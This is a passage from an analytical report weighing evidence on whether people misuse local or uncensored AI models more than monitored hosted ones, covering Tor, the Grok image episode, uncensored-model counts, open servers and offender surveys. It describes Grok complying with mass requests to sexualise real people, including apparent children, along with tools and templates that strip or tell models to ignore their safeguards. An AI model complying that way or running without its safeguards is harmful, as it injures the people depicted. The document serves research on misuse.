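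EJMR's administrators changed the naming system on 17 May 2023, the day after the researchers released a summary of their findings, and again in July, the day after the researchers first presented them in public. Users therefore learned that their old posts were traceable just as the site was trying to make new ones untraceable. In *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025), the same researchers write that the announcement "significantly changed the content and discourse" on the site, but their data end at the announcement and they give no figures for the change.

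A count of toxic posts before and after May 2023 would be valuable, because users hadn't chosen to lose their anonymity, but no such count appears to exist. The forum's later decline is a poor substitute, because Google searches for the site had been falling for about eight years, starting well before anyone broke the naming system. Bresnahan, Archibong and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the Status of Social Media Use in Economics*, surveyed members of the American Economic Association and found that only 5.8% of respondents currently read EJMR, while more had read it in the past.

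Monthly posts rose from around 40,000 to 70,000 when the pandemic began, even though searches continued to fall. Almost all of the increase was in the off-topic forums. A shrinking audience may have been writing more, with less of it about the site's subject.

EJMR then went offline for most of August 2026. Times Higher Education's *Controversial economics discussion board back online after outage* (2026) quotes Ederer, who thinks abuse had gradually crowded out the useful information while economists found other places to get it. Alice Wu, an economist whose research first drew wide attention to sexism on the site, suggests that new PhD students know its reputation and stay away, and that similar conversations may have moved elsewhere. Neither attributes the decline to fear of being traced.

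### What people do with a privacy tool

Tor is a closer parallel to a local model than EJMR is, because it is a tool for hiding what one does online rather than an anonymous place to talk. It passes a person's internet traffic through computers run by several volunteers, so that no single volunteer can see both who the person is and which site they are visiting. It also gives access to hidden sites that ordinary browsers can't reach. Some sell drugs or share images of child abuse, while others are versions of ordinary websites for people whose governments block the originals.

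For *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson ran a small share of the computers through which people enter Tor. They could tell whether users were heading for hidden sites, but not what users did there. On an average day, about 6.7% of users went to hidden sites, and the rest visited the ordinary web.

The 6.7% figure could be higher or lower than the true rate of misuse. It includes people who read a newspaper's hidden site and leaves out people who use Tor to send threats through an ordinary website. It is also a daily figure, so the share who visit a hidden site at some point in a year could be much larger. Still, the study makes it unlikely that most people who want strong privacy want it in order to reach the places where illegal trade is concentrated.

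The share was about 7.8% in free countries and 4.8% in countries that are not free. Jardine and colleagues think this is because people under repressive governments need Tor to read or write what people elsewhere can read and write openly. This is a selection effect. When more people have an innocent reason to use a privacy tool, a smaller share of its users want it for something else.

Local models should follow the same pattern. If most people install one to save money or protect their clients' confidentiality, the average local user will be fairly harmless, and S, these users' attempt rate before the move relative to the average, will be close to 1. If most install one because a hosted service has banned them, S will be much higher. The Tor figures give no information about T, because the researchers didn't know what the same people had done before they installed Tor.

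### Millions of requests in plain view

In the first days of 2026, a very large number of people publicly misused Grok, an AI chatbot built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Users could reply to a posted photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it or put them in a bikini. Grok then published the altered picture in the same conversation. Anyone, including the person in the photograph, could see the request and the account that had made it.

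The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted more broadly and over 11 days. It estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

These are counts of images, so one person could have asked for hundreds, and some people may have asked for pictures of themselves or of someone who had agreed. Even allowing generously for both, the number of attempts to humiliate real people must have been very large.

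Neither estimate separates accounts under real names from accounts under nicknames, so it is unclear how many of the people responsible the public could identify. But X could link every request to an account, and often to an email address, a phone number or a payment card. In the terms used for Naver, these people had accountable anonymity at most, and they still made the requests.

Grok also seldom refused, so an attempt usually succeeded, and making one took a single line of text and was free. People had good reason to think the behaviour was acceptable, because they could see thousands of others doing it and X's owner, Elon Musk, had joined in by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times found that Grok had posted only about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, so output rose about fourteenfold. The image-editing feature was also new, so it is impossible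 to say how much of the increase was due to his example.

The episode shows that a tool can attract mass misuse without hiding its users' identities. A crowd that tolerated the abuse and a model that complied with requests were enough, at least for a kind of abuse that many of those involved seem to have treated as a joke. But the episode was a poor test of accountability, because X had given its identifiable users little reason to expect a penalty. In the deterrence formula, p was low even though everybody could see the act.

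X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. Subscribers have given the company their payment details, so the restriction made users more identifiable. But it also put a price on each account and shut out everyone who wouldn't pay, which could explain the whole fall. A few days later, X announced it would stop Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

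The restrictions worked better in public than in private. Reuters reporters later asked the Grok chatbot directly to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though the flood of pictures on the public account had stopped. The tests measured how often the model complied, so they can't show how many people who had made such pictures in public went on making them in private.

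An uncensored local model refuses no more requests than Grok did, and an image model on a home computer costs nothing per picture once it is installed. But its user doesn't see other people making similar requests and has no instant audience. People who wanted to amuse their followers or humiliate a woman in front of her own followers would still have to publish the picture from some account, where a moderator could act. Those who wanted the picture for themselves would lose nothing by using a private model, and the public counts from X can't distinguish between the two groups.

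## What can be seen of local and hosted use

Nobody can count the prompts that people type into models on their own computers, but researchers can count the uncensored models that people publish and examine servers whose owners have left them open to the internet. For hosted models, AI companies publish figures on the accounts they ban. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this evidence comes from real use, but hardly anyone collected it to measure how often people attempt harm, and the percentages are easy to misread.

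### Counting uncensored models

Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. 10a Labs searched it for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of them as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies.

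In earlier studies, Sokhansanj (2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*) counted 8,608 uncensored models, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*) counted 11,598.

| Study | Data up to | Method | Total | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links between models and training data | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
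| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Not reported |

Sokhansanj counted originals and copies together, so his total is comparable with 10a Labs' combined figure of 11,635, which covers six more months. He also relied on keywords, including "roleplay", in a model's name, tags or description, so his total could include models made for fantasy games that still refuse harmful requests.

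Lin and colleagues wanted to find uncensored models that aren't described as uncensored. They mapped which models people had built from which others, and on what training data, then trained a program to infer from these links whether a model was uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 models that the program had labelled uncensored and judged that all of them were.

But they used "uncensored" in a broader sense. Their total includes general-purpose models, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, that developers had released without moderation, so nobody had removed safeguards from them. These models account for much of the difference in downloads. The ten most popular models on their list had 85 million downloads, nearly half of the total. Three general-purpose Mistral models alone had 42.5 million, almost as many as all 8,608 models in Sokhansanj's data.

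### Why downloads don't measure attempts

Hugging Face publishes how many times a model is downloaded, but not how many people use it. As Sokhansanj points out, someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new one. Other people presumably download a model out of curiosity and never use it.

A single download can also serve many people. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Those users sent their prompts to someone else's server rather than running a model locally.

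Download counts are at best a rough guide to m, the share of users who move to local models. They don't show what those users asked for before or after the move, so they can't help estimate S or T.

The number of models is an even weaker guide, because it can rise without any rise in demand. In late 2025 a free tool called Heretic let people uncensor a model with a single typed command. Before its release, according to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month, and afterwards about 338. But the number of new applications using such models had started to climb months earlier. 10a Labs links that growth to Ollama, which had made uncensored models easier to install. This fits the situational theory that small obstacles matter, although it concerns software developers rather than people who attempt harm.

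### A quarter of applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. Software classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards.

The figure of one quarter is a share of published tools, so it does not mean that a quarter of the people who use uncensored models are criminals. A tool may have thousands of users or none. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to "likes") between them, or roughly seven each, so most of them probably had few users.

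The classification is also uncertain. It labelled the other 75% of applications "ambiguous" and none harmless, even though general chatbots made up 37% of the total and document-processing tools 16%. Another 16% were cybersecurity tools, which are hard to classify because people who test a company's defences with permission use much the same software as people who break in. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure their accuracy.

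Some people clearly seek out uncensored models to commit crimes. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to these models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own versions of criminal chatbots that others sell. This is a selection effect, since people on a criminal forum had presumably formed their intentions before they chose the model.

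However, the selection is far from complete. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-backed groups, financially motivated criminals and sellers of spyware who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, even though Anthropic monitors its use. They may have judged that a more capable model was worth the risk of losing an account. If many committed offenders make the same choice, S will be lower than one would expect from the forums.

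### What an uncensored model adds

Two of these studies tested how often uncensored models comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 requests to 20 modified models and a few unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. Lin and colleagues sent 55 requests to each model in their sample. The uncensored models answered without refusing 69% of the time and the others 23%.

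The two studies scored answers differently. Sokhansanj counted nonsense as a failure to comply, while Lin and colleagues searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, so a useless reply could count as compliance. Even so, both found that an "uncensored" model refuses a fair number of requests and that an ordinary open-weight model complies with about one in five.

These are success rates per request, and researchers made the requests. Sokhansanj's figures suggest that if people made the same requests of both kinds of model, about four times as many would succeed on the uncensored ones. The real gap is probably smaller, because nearly all of his requests were blunt, and a determined person can reword a refused request.

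### Two servers, watched for a day

Some people who run their own models accidentally let strangers read what they type. llama.cpp, a free program for running models, can act as a server that other computers connect to, and one setting shows the prompts to anyone who finds the server. The program's documentation advises against turning this setting on for real use.

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers on the open internet at any one time, and 117 that displayed their prompts. Of those 117, 50 showed only a stock test question about physics and 44 showed no prompt (UpGuard, 2025). Most of the others also seemed to belong to people trying out a model, with prompts for tasks such as multiple-choice quizzes, but three ran long erotic role-plays.

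UpGuard then monitored two of the role-play servers, which were in frequent use. It copied their prompts once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. It sorted these into 108 scenarios by comparing how the messages began. Five of the scenarios were sexual and involved fictional children.

Five in 108 is 4.6%, but this is not a reliable estimate for local models in general, because the scenarios came from just two servers. UpGuard chose those servers because they were busy and because it already knew that people used them for erotic role-play. A day of observing two servers used for homework help might have produced a rate of zero. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of what people do with local models, the true rate would probably be anywhere between 2% and 10%.

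The five scenarios didn't necessarily come from five people, either. One user could have written them all, or several people could have shared a single one, and UpGuard couldn't tell how many people used each server. The share of servers that produced this material also depends on which servers are counted. It was two of all 117, or 1.7%, but two of 23, or 9%, after leaving out the 94 that showed nothing or only the test question.

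It is also debatable whether private fiction of this kind counts as an attempt, since that depends on whether the writing is itself harmful or is meant to lead to harm. UpGuard calls it repellent, "if not illegal".

People make similar requests on hosted services. OpenAI has seen users try to get its models to write stories that put minors in sexual situations, and it bans those users. It reports them to the American child-protection centre only when apparent abuse material is involved, so many such requests would not appear in its published count of reports. UpGuard's finding therefore shows that people request this material in private, but it can't show that they do so more often than on ChatGPT.

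UpGuard's method was also much better suited to finding long role-plays than short, dangerous questions. It could have missed a single question about poison if someone asked it between two checks, or on one of the 115 servers that UpGuard didn't follow for a day. The lack of such questions in its data is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

### A scan of 175,000 servers

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a much larger study of how people had set up their models. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys (a company that maps the internet) recorded 175,108 servers running Ollama that anyone could reach.

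The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. Those prompts belonged to about 2% of all the models observed (0.25 × 0.075). The researchers couldn't see how the other three-quarters were set up.

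In the same scan, at least 201 servers (about 0.1%) had a standard "uncensored" template that tells the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because it includes only instructions that the researchers could read. *The silent substrate*, a Computer Weekly article by one of the researchers, mentions 1,385 servers (0.8%) in the scan that were set up for writing malware, developing ways to exploit software flaws or other offensive security work. On closer inspection, some of these seemed to be running legitimate research tools.

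A system prompt shows how someone configured a model, but not what people asked it. A novelist might install the same "uncensored" template as a fraudster, and a fraudster could ask a model with ordinary instructions to write convincing emails from a bank. So the share of servers on which people attempted harm could be well above or well below 7.5%.

### Why open servers are unusual

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A server becomes visible to strangers when someone changes that setting, or installs the program in a way that changes it, without a firewall. The scans therefore miss nearly everyone who runs a model at home in the usual way, the group whose behaviour matters most here.

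Many open servers don't seem to be in homes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day for a year and found open Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. Fewer than half of the addresses had a registered name that gave some indication of what kind of network they belonged to. Of those, 57% appeared to belong to cloud or hosting companies and 15% to home internet connections.

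SentinelLABS attributed more of the servers to homes. It placed 32% on telecom and residential networks, or 56% under a classification that counts every fixed-line provider. The two teams used different methods, and neither could identify the owner of a typical server.

Much of what Xu and colleagues found may have been short-lived or experimental. About a quarter of the addresses they recorded appeared on only one day. The most common model was a tiny one of 271 megabytes, which is probably more useful for testing an installation than for serious work.

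Strangers can use an open server too, so its prompts may not come from its owner. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign that sent simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI servers to find out which models they ran. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use such servers to produce spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense.

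Criminals who borrow other people's servers would make local use look worse than it is, while careful criminals who keep their own servers closed would make it look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it isn't possible to correct the 7.5% for either.

### Open-weight models behind a paid account

Many people use open-weight models without running them themselves. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of OpenRouter's traffic.

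By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Role-play accounted for about 52% of open-weight use, and programming for another 15% to 20%. The researchers think role-play is so common partly because open-weight models are often less restricted by content filters.

The 52% includes fantasy games and ordinary storytelling as well as adult content, and the researchers had no access to the prompts to separate them, so it doesn't show how much people want to do what hosted services forbid. Closed models also handled about 42% of all role-play tokens, so a large part of the demand was for content that closed models would produce. Token counts also exaggerate the number of people involved, because one person with a long-running story can produce as much text as thousands who each ask a quick question.

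The sample also leaves out the people who care most about privacy. OpenRouter's software labelled about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Someone planning a crime would have good reason to decline the discount, which would keep their prompts out of the sample.

The study also provides little evidence about uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. OpenRouter's customers have accounts and payment details, which makes them more like users of a hosted chatbot than like people running a model on a laptop.

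Researchers have found role-play everywhere they have looked, including on OpenRouter, on UpGuard's busiest servers and among the applications and forum listings that Lin and colleagues studied. This fits the SIDE model's prediction about explicit fiction but only weakly supports it, because nobody has measured how much role-play the same people did before they changed tools. Long stories are also much easier to notice than brief criminal requests.

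### What hosted providers count

Comparing local with hosted use requires knowing what share of hosted users attempt harm, or what share of their prompts involve such an attempt. The providers' enforcement figures come closest, but they are totals, published without the overall number of users or prompts needed to calculate a share.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 16 times the 690,000 it banned a year earlier. It is very unlikely that people became 16 times as inclined to misuse Claude within a year. The company may have gained many users, detected more violations or dealt with more automated sign-ups. The figure may also cover more kinds of violation than before, because the company's 2025 explanation of it mentioned only the usage policy.

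Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it had in either period, so nobody outside the company can calculate a ban rate. Even that rate would be hard to interpret, because a person can open a second account after losing the first, and a fraudster may open hundreds.

Reports of child abuse material have the same problem. OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 a year later. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files with known images, so they are weak evidence of what people asked the model to write.

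Published case studies are even less representative. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Readers could learn from them how a spy uses Claude, but couldn't estimate how common spying is among its users.

Enforcement data also don't include people who were deterred from asking by monitoring. A low rate of misuse on a hosted service could therefore mean that few people want to do harm, or that many do but hold back.

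### A free gateway with no account

The closest thing to a public rate of misuse for a hosted model comes from WildChat, a dataset released in 2024. Researchers collected about a million conversations through a website that let people use ChatGPT for free without an account. Automated filters flagged about a tenth of the users' messages as toxic.

A website like this makes users less identifiable but still monitors them. Visitors gave no name or payment card, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and share their conversations. ChatGPT also refused some of their requests, and visitors who reworded those requests may have increased the number of flagged messages.

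One message in ten is a lot, but a message flagged as "toxic" isn't necessarily harmful. These filters respond to sexual and abusive language, so they can flag an explicit love story and miss a polite request for help with fraud. The website may also have attracted unusual visitors, including people who couldn't get an account or didn't want one. The conversations were with early versions of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people ask of models that can now do a day's work on their own.

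### The figures side by side

| Source | Figure | Denominator | What counted as harm | Who is included | Refusals and deterrents already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 25% | 1,643 applications on GitHub | A purpose that software judged malicious | Programmers who publish their code | Few refusals, but the code is public |
| UpGuard | 4.6% | 108 role-play scenarios | Sexual scenarios with fictional children | Unknown users of two busy servers | Apparently few |
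| Vicens | 7.5% | System prompts that researchers could read | Instructions that could enable harm | People who set up open servers | Varies, since many of the models still refuse |
| Computer Weekly | 0.8% | 175,108 open servers | Set-up for malware, exploits or other offensive security work | People who set up open servers | Varies, since many of the models still refuse |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | No rate of harm (52% role-play) | Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter | Nothing, as role-play includes harmless games | Customers who agreed to share data | Accounts, payment details and most models' own refusals |
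| WildChat | About 10% | Users' messages | Language that filters flagged as toxic | Visitors who agreed to be recorded | ChatGPT's refusals and the recording itself |
| Anthropic | No rate (11.4 million bans) | Not published | Any violation that led to a ban | Everyone with an account | Refusals, monitoring and earlier bans |

The figures from Vicens and Computer Weekly can be compared, up to a point, because they come from the same scan. If about 2% of the models had instructions that could enable harm, it is plausible that 0.8% of the servers were set up for hacking. But both figures concern open servers, so comparing them doesn't show how local and hosted use differ.

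UpGuard and WildChat both involve text that people typed, but their figures of 4.6% and 10% can't show whether private users behave better, because they measure different things. UpGuard counted one narrow category of scenario, while WildChat's filters flagged toxic language in general. Those filters would presumably have flagged a large share of UpGuard's 952 messages, since the servers were there for erotic role-play, and the resulting rate could be many times higher than 4.6%.

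A shared definition wouldn't be enough either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people on a hosted service send 20 messages each in a month. Thirty of them want help with something harmful, and each asks four times because the model keeps refusing. Another 100 enthusiasts with uncensored local models send 200 messages each. Six of them want help with something harmful, and each gets an answer the first time.

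| Setting | People | Messages | People who attempt harm | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 1,000 | 20,000 | 30 (3%) | 120 (0.6%) |
| Local models | 100 | 20,000 | 6 (6%) | 6 (0.03%) |

The share of people who attempt misuse is twice as high among local users, but the share of messages that are attempts is 20 times as high on the hosted service. Refusals inflate the hosted message figure, and heavy harmless use dilutes the local one. Both distortions are likely in practice, so even accurate message records could make misuse look more common in the wrong group unless they showed which messages came from the same person.

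## Surveys and criminal cases

A log of prompts seldom shows why someone typed them, or what the same person would have done with a different tool. Researchers can ask people directly in anonymous surveys, and the police may learn something from a computer they seize. But surveys rely on people to be honest about acts that could send them to prison, and criminal cases include only people who were caught.

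### If nobody would ever find out

Psychologists have asked for decades whether people would commit crimes if they faced no consequences, most often about rape. *Rape Proclivity Among Males* (Malamuth, 1981) brought together several studies that asked male college students how likely they would be to rape if they could be sure of not being caught. On average, about 35% indicated some likelihood. Roughly 20% of men starting college did so in a 2021 study by Palmer and colleagues, as described in *Do Environmental Cues to Discovery Influence the Likelihood to Rape?* (Hahnel-Peeters, Goetz and Goetz, 2022).

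Malamuth found that men who reported a higher likelihood were more like convicted rapists in their beliefs about rape and in what aroused them, and were more aggressive towards women in a laboratory. So these answers probably reflect a real inclination in at least some of the men.

A man who answers yes could be like Ben in the earlier deterrence example, who holds back only because he might be caught, or like Carl, who would go ahead anyway. His answer alone therefore doesn't show that secrecy would change what he does. To estimate T, researchers also need to ask the same people whether they would act if they might be caught.

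Hahnel-Peeters and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, people rated what they would do if they could stop time and if they could become invisible. Their answers hardly differed, but this was a weak test because discovery is unlikely in both situations.

In the second, more realistic experiment, participants imagined meeting an attractive person in three settings and rated how likely they would be to try to coerce that person into sex. Discovery was least likely in the setting where they were far from home and the person had passed out at a party that was nearly over. It was most likely in the setting where they were at their regular bar and the person's friends saw them leave in the same direction. The share of answers that were at least "undecided" was 16% where discovery was least likely, 14% in the middle setting and 18% where it was most likely. These differences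 could easily be due to chance.

Taken literally, the answers imply a T of about 1. But someone ashamed to admit that witnesses make a difference might give the same answer all three times. The settings also differed in other ways, and the researchers suggest that people may feel protected when their own friends are nearby.

Wording made a much larger difference than the risk of discovery. In the first experiment, which asked only about "having sex", 40% of women and 48% of men were at least undecided. In the second, which asked about coercion, the figures were 7% and 19%. Some people in the first experiment may have been imagining casual sex with a willing partner.

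### Surveys of men about offences against children

The largest recent surveys to ask about impunity concern child sexual abuse. UNSW's *Identifying and understanding child sexual offending behaviours and attitudes among Australian men* (2023), by Michael Salter and colleagues, reports anonymous answers from 1,945 men who were asked whether they would have sexual contact with a child "if no one would find out". The share who said they would was 5.7% for children aged 12 to 14, 4.6% for ages 10 to 12 and 4.0% for children under 10.

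The same researchers surveyed about 1,500 men in Britain and about 1,500 in the United States. According to Childlight's *The nature of online offending against children* (2023), just over 1 in 20 men across the three countries said they were "definitely" or "highly likely" to have sexual contact with a child aged 10 to 14 if nobody would find out. Between 13% and 16% gave an answer other than "never". These higher figures are a weaker measure of how many men would offend, because they include men who chose a mild answer such as "unlikely", possibly just because they disliked absolute statements.

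Even the lower figures may be too high. When few people would truthfully say yes, a small number of careless answers can inflate the total. Suppose 1,000 men take a survey. Of these, 950 read the question properly, and 10 of those truthfully answer yes. The other 50 click at random, and 25 of them choose yes. The result is 3.5%, more than three times the true rate.

Salter and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing 732 of the original 2,697 participants for failing an attention check, admitting to dishonest answers or falling outside the group being studied. But the men came from a commercial panel of people who take surveys, and 15.4% identified as Indigenous, compared with 3.4% of the population. Weighting the answers corrects that imbalance, but it can't correct for careless answers. Some men also presumably lied to hide what they would do, which would make the figures too low.

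The surveys give a rough idea of how many of these men had already offended. Nearly 1 in 10 reported at least one online sexual offence against a child at some point in their lives, and these men were two to three times as likely as the others to say they would have contact with a child if nobody found out. Suppose 10 men in 100 have offended online and are 2.5 times as likely to say yes. They then account for

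(10 × 2.5) / (10 × 2.5 + 90) ≈ 22%

of the yes answers. Nearly four in five come from men who reported no online offence.

If those men meant what they said, fear of discovery might hold many people back. But some may have hidden an earlier offence or clicked carelessly, and others may have offended only in person. Imagining an act also takes no planning and hurts nobody, so the question leaves out much of what stops people in real life. People also never have the guaranteed secrecy described in the question, since even someone with a local model has a computer that the police could seize.

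Childlight also found that men who had offended online were twice as likely to use privacy software. Offenders could have adopted the software to hide what they do, or the software could have made some men bold enough to offend. The survey had no question about which came first.

### People who make sexual images of others

Surveys about sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual images of real people who did not agree to them, cover what people have done rather than what they might do. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% of them had made, shared or threatened to share such images. Another 1.4% had done the same with images altered without AI, and 18% had deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes.

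*AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) found much higher rates among 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29. Of these, 11.8% said they had made fake sexual content of someone close to them, and 12.6% said they had shared it. Among men, 14% said they had made it, compared with 10% of women.

Estimates for American teenagers differ even more. Thorn, a child-protection charity, describes its survey in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and gives the share who admitted making the images in *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* and Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) report two more surveys.

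| Survey | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedrih | 7,231 adults in three countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes | 3.2% |
| G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido | 1,210 people in Spain aged 16–29 | Making fake sexual content of someone close | 11.8% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Making deepfake nudes of others | 2% |
| Fowler | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Making AI sexual content, or knowing someone who had | Nearly 20% |
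| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Making an image with a tool that digitally undresses people, with or without consent | 55.3% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Steel's figure includes images made with consent, and Fowler's includes teenagers who only knew someone else who had made them. Thorn also ran its survey in 2024, when fewer teenagers may have known about the tools. These differences don't seem large enough to explain a gap between 2% and 55%, so how each survey recruited people, or how willing they were to admit making such images, probably matters too. Using one of these rates as a baseline for misuse could give an estimate many times too high or too low.

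The motives are often trivial. In Umbach's survey, people most often said they had made the images to experiment with the technology or to show off, and had shared them for fun. But 22% of those who made them and 26% of those who shared them wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12% and 20% respectively wanted money. The people in the images were most often current or former partners.

### Mostly websites and apps

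These surveys did not ask whether people used a local model, which makes them less useful here. The evidence on which tools people use comes mainly from small samples and suggests that many use tools simpler than a local model.

Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexualized deepfake images. One had searched Google for a website and "just put the picture in". Others used apps that remove clothing from a photograph, or a friend's subscription to video-editing tools. Several were surprised at how easy the images were to make.

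About 2% of the 1,200 young people in Thorn's survey had made deepfakes. According to Education Week (2025), 71% of this group found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine, but these percentages are very uncertain because the group included only about 24 people.

People with more technical skill have other options. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied people who exchange tools for making these images. On 4chan, an anonymous forum, the study found 156 add-on files that adapt an image model to produce pictures of particular people, covering 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, where users tended to be less skilled, it found links to 54 commercial undressing apps. The add-on files suggest that some people on 4chan control their own image models, although someone could also use such a file on a rented computer.

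When someone uploads a colleague's photograph to an undressing website, the site's operator can see the picture and may have the user's payment details. But the operator sells exactly this service and has little reason to object. These users, like the people who publicly asked Grok to undress women, seem to care more about whether a tool will comply than about whether anyone can observe them using it.

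Switching to a local model would therefore remove little deterrence for such a person. It could even make the attempt harder, because installing an image model and its add-ons takes more effort than visiting a website. The switch would remove more deterrence for someone who had used only a service that refuses requests and bans users.

### Would they have offended anyway?

A few of the people Flynn and colleagues interviewed suggested that the technology itself had prompted their offending. One wanted to "see what's possible" and enjoyed the "buzz" of managing it. Another said that using AI at work was part of how he got involved. Curiosity was especially common among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools.

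However, seven of the ten had also abused real sexual images, for example by sharing a partner's pictures without permission. For them, the new tool may have been another way to do what they already did. The other three reported no such history, but three people are far too few to estimate how many start abusing images because of AI. People also have a reason to blame curiosity, since it makes them look less malicious.

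One man had circulated fake images of an employee after their relationship ended. He said he was normally "not a person who would hurt anybody" and was surprised at how far he had gone. His account fits the theory that small obstacles stop people from acting in anger. If making the pictures had taken him a week of study, he might have calmed down first. But he sent them to groups from their workplace, so he can't have been relying on secrecy.

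Another man, who impersonated a former partner on dating apps, took more care and avoided using pictures "that could be traced to me". Fear of being identified changed how he committed the abuse but didn't stop him. None of the ten had faced legal consequences, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), so the risk they ran was probably low.

Friends' approval also played a large part. One man recalled that his friends were "in awe" of an image and that nobody told him not to send it. He was following his group's norms, as the SIDE model would predict. He would not have won his friends' approval if he had kept the image on his own computer.

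These interviews support the idea that ease and approval can draw in people who might not otherwise have offended. They are much weaker evidence that privacy does so, because all ten interviewees shared what they made. People who make images alone and tell no one may have different motives, and the interviews didn't include anyone like that.

### What chatbot users think about privacy

The 300 ChatGPT users surveyed in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, described earlier, doubted on average that their chats would stay private, and most considered those chats sensitive. Yet many had asked about their health, 35% had discussed their finances, and 13% had asked for legal guidance.

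People who confide in a service despite doubting that it is private may not behave very differently after they move to a local model, at least when their secrets are lawful.

The researchers also asked each participant to judge 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained the participant's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied who received the data, for what purpose, and whether the participant had consented. Participants were more accepting if they had consented, or if the company had made the chats anonymous or removed personal information. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism.

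This suggests that many ordinary users would dislike a provider reading their chats, even for a purpose they might support. Some could move to local models for that reason, with no wish to misuse them, which would bring S closer to 1. But the survey measured opinions about sharing data, and nobody checked whether the participants switched.

Organisations have clearer reasons to switch. The same researchers cite work on medicine, journalism and fact-checking, where many organisations have adopted open models to protect patients, clients or their own confidential information. The therapist on r/LocalLLaMA likewise kept a model local to protect patients. A survey of ChatGPT users can't show how common such motives are among individuals, because it leaves out anyone who cared enough about privacy to stop using ChatGPT.

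### Who ends up in court

A criminal case can provide details that no survey will, such as what someone typed, when they installed a model and what they did with its answers. It can prove that a particular kind of misuse happens. But the people who end up in court are a very unusual selection of those who misuse privately run models.

A local user has no provider to report them, so a case has to start some other way. The user may share, sell or boast about what they made, a victim or relative may find it, or the police may search the computer because they suspect a different crime. Someone who keeps the material private, and whom nobody suspects, is unlikely to appear in any court record.

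An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 people make illegal images on their own computers. The police catch 20 of the 100 who share their images. The other 900 keep the images to themselves, and the police catch 9 of them while investigating something else.

| | People | Caught | Share of court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share their images | 100 | 20 | 69% |
| Keep them private | 900 | 9 | 31% |

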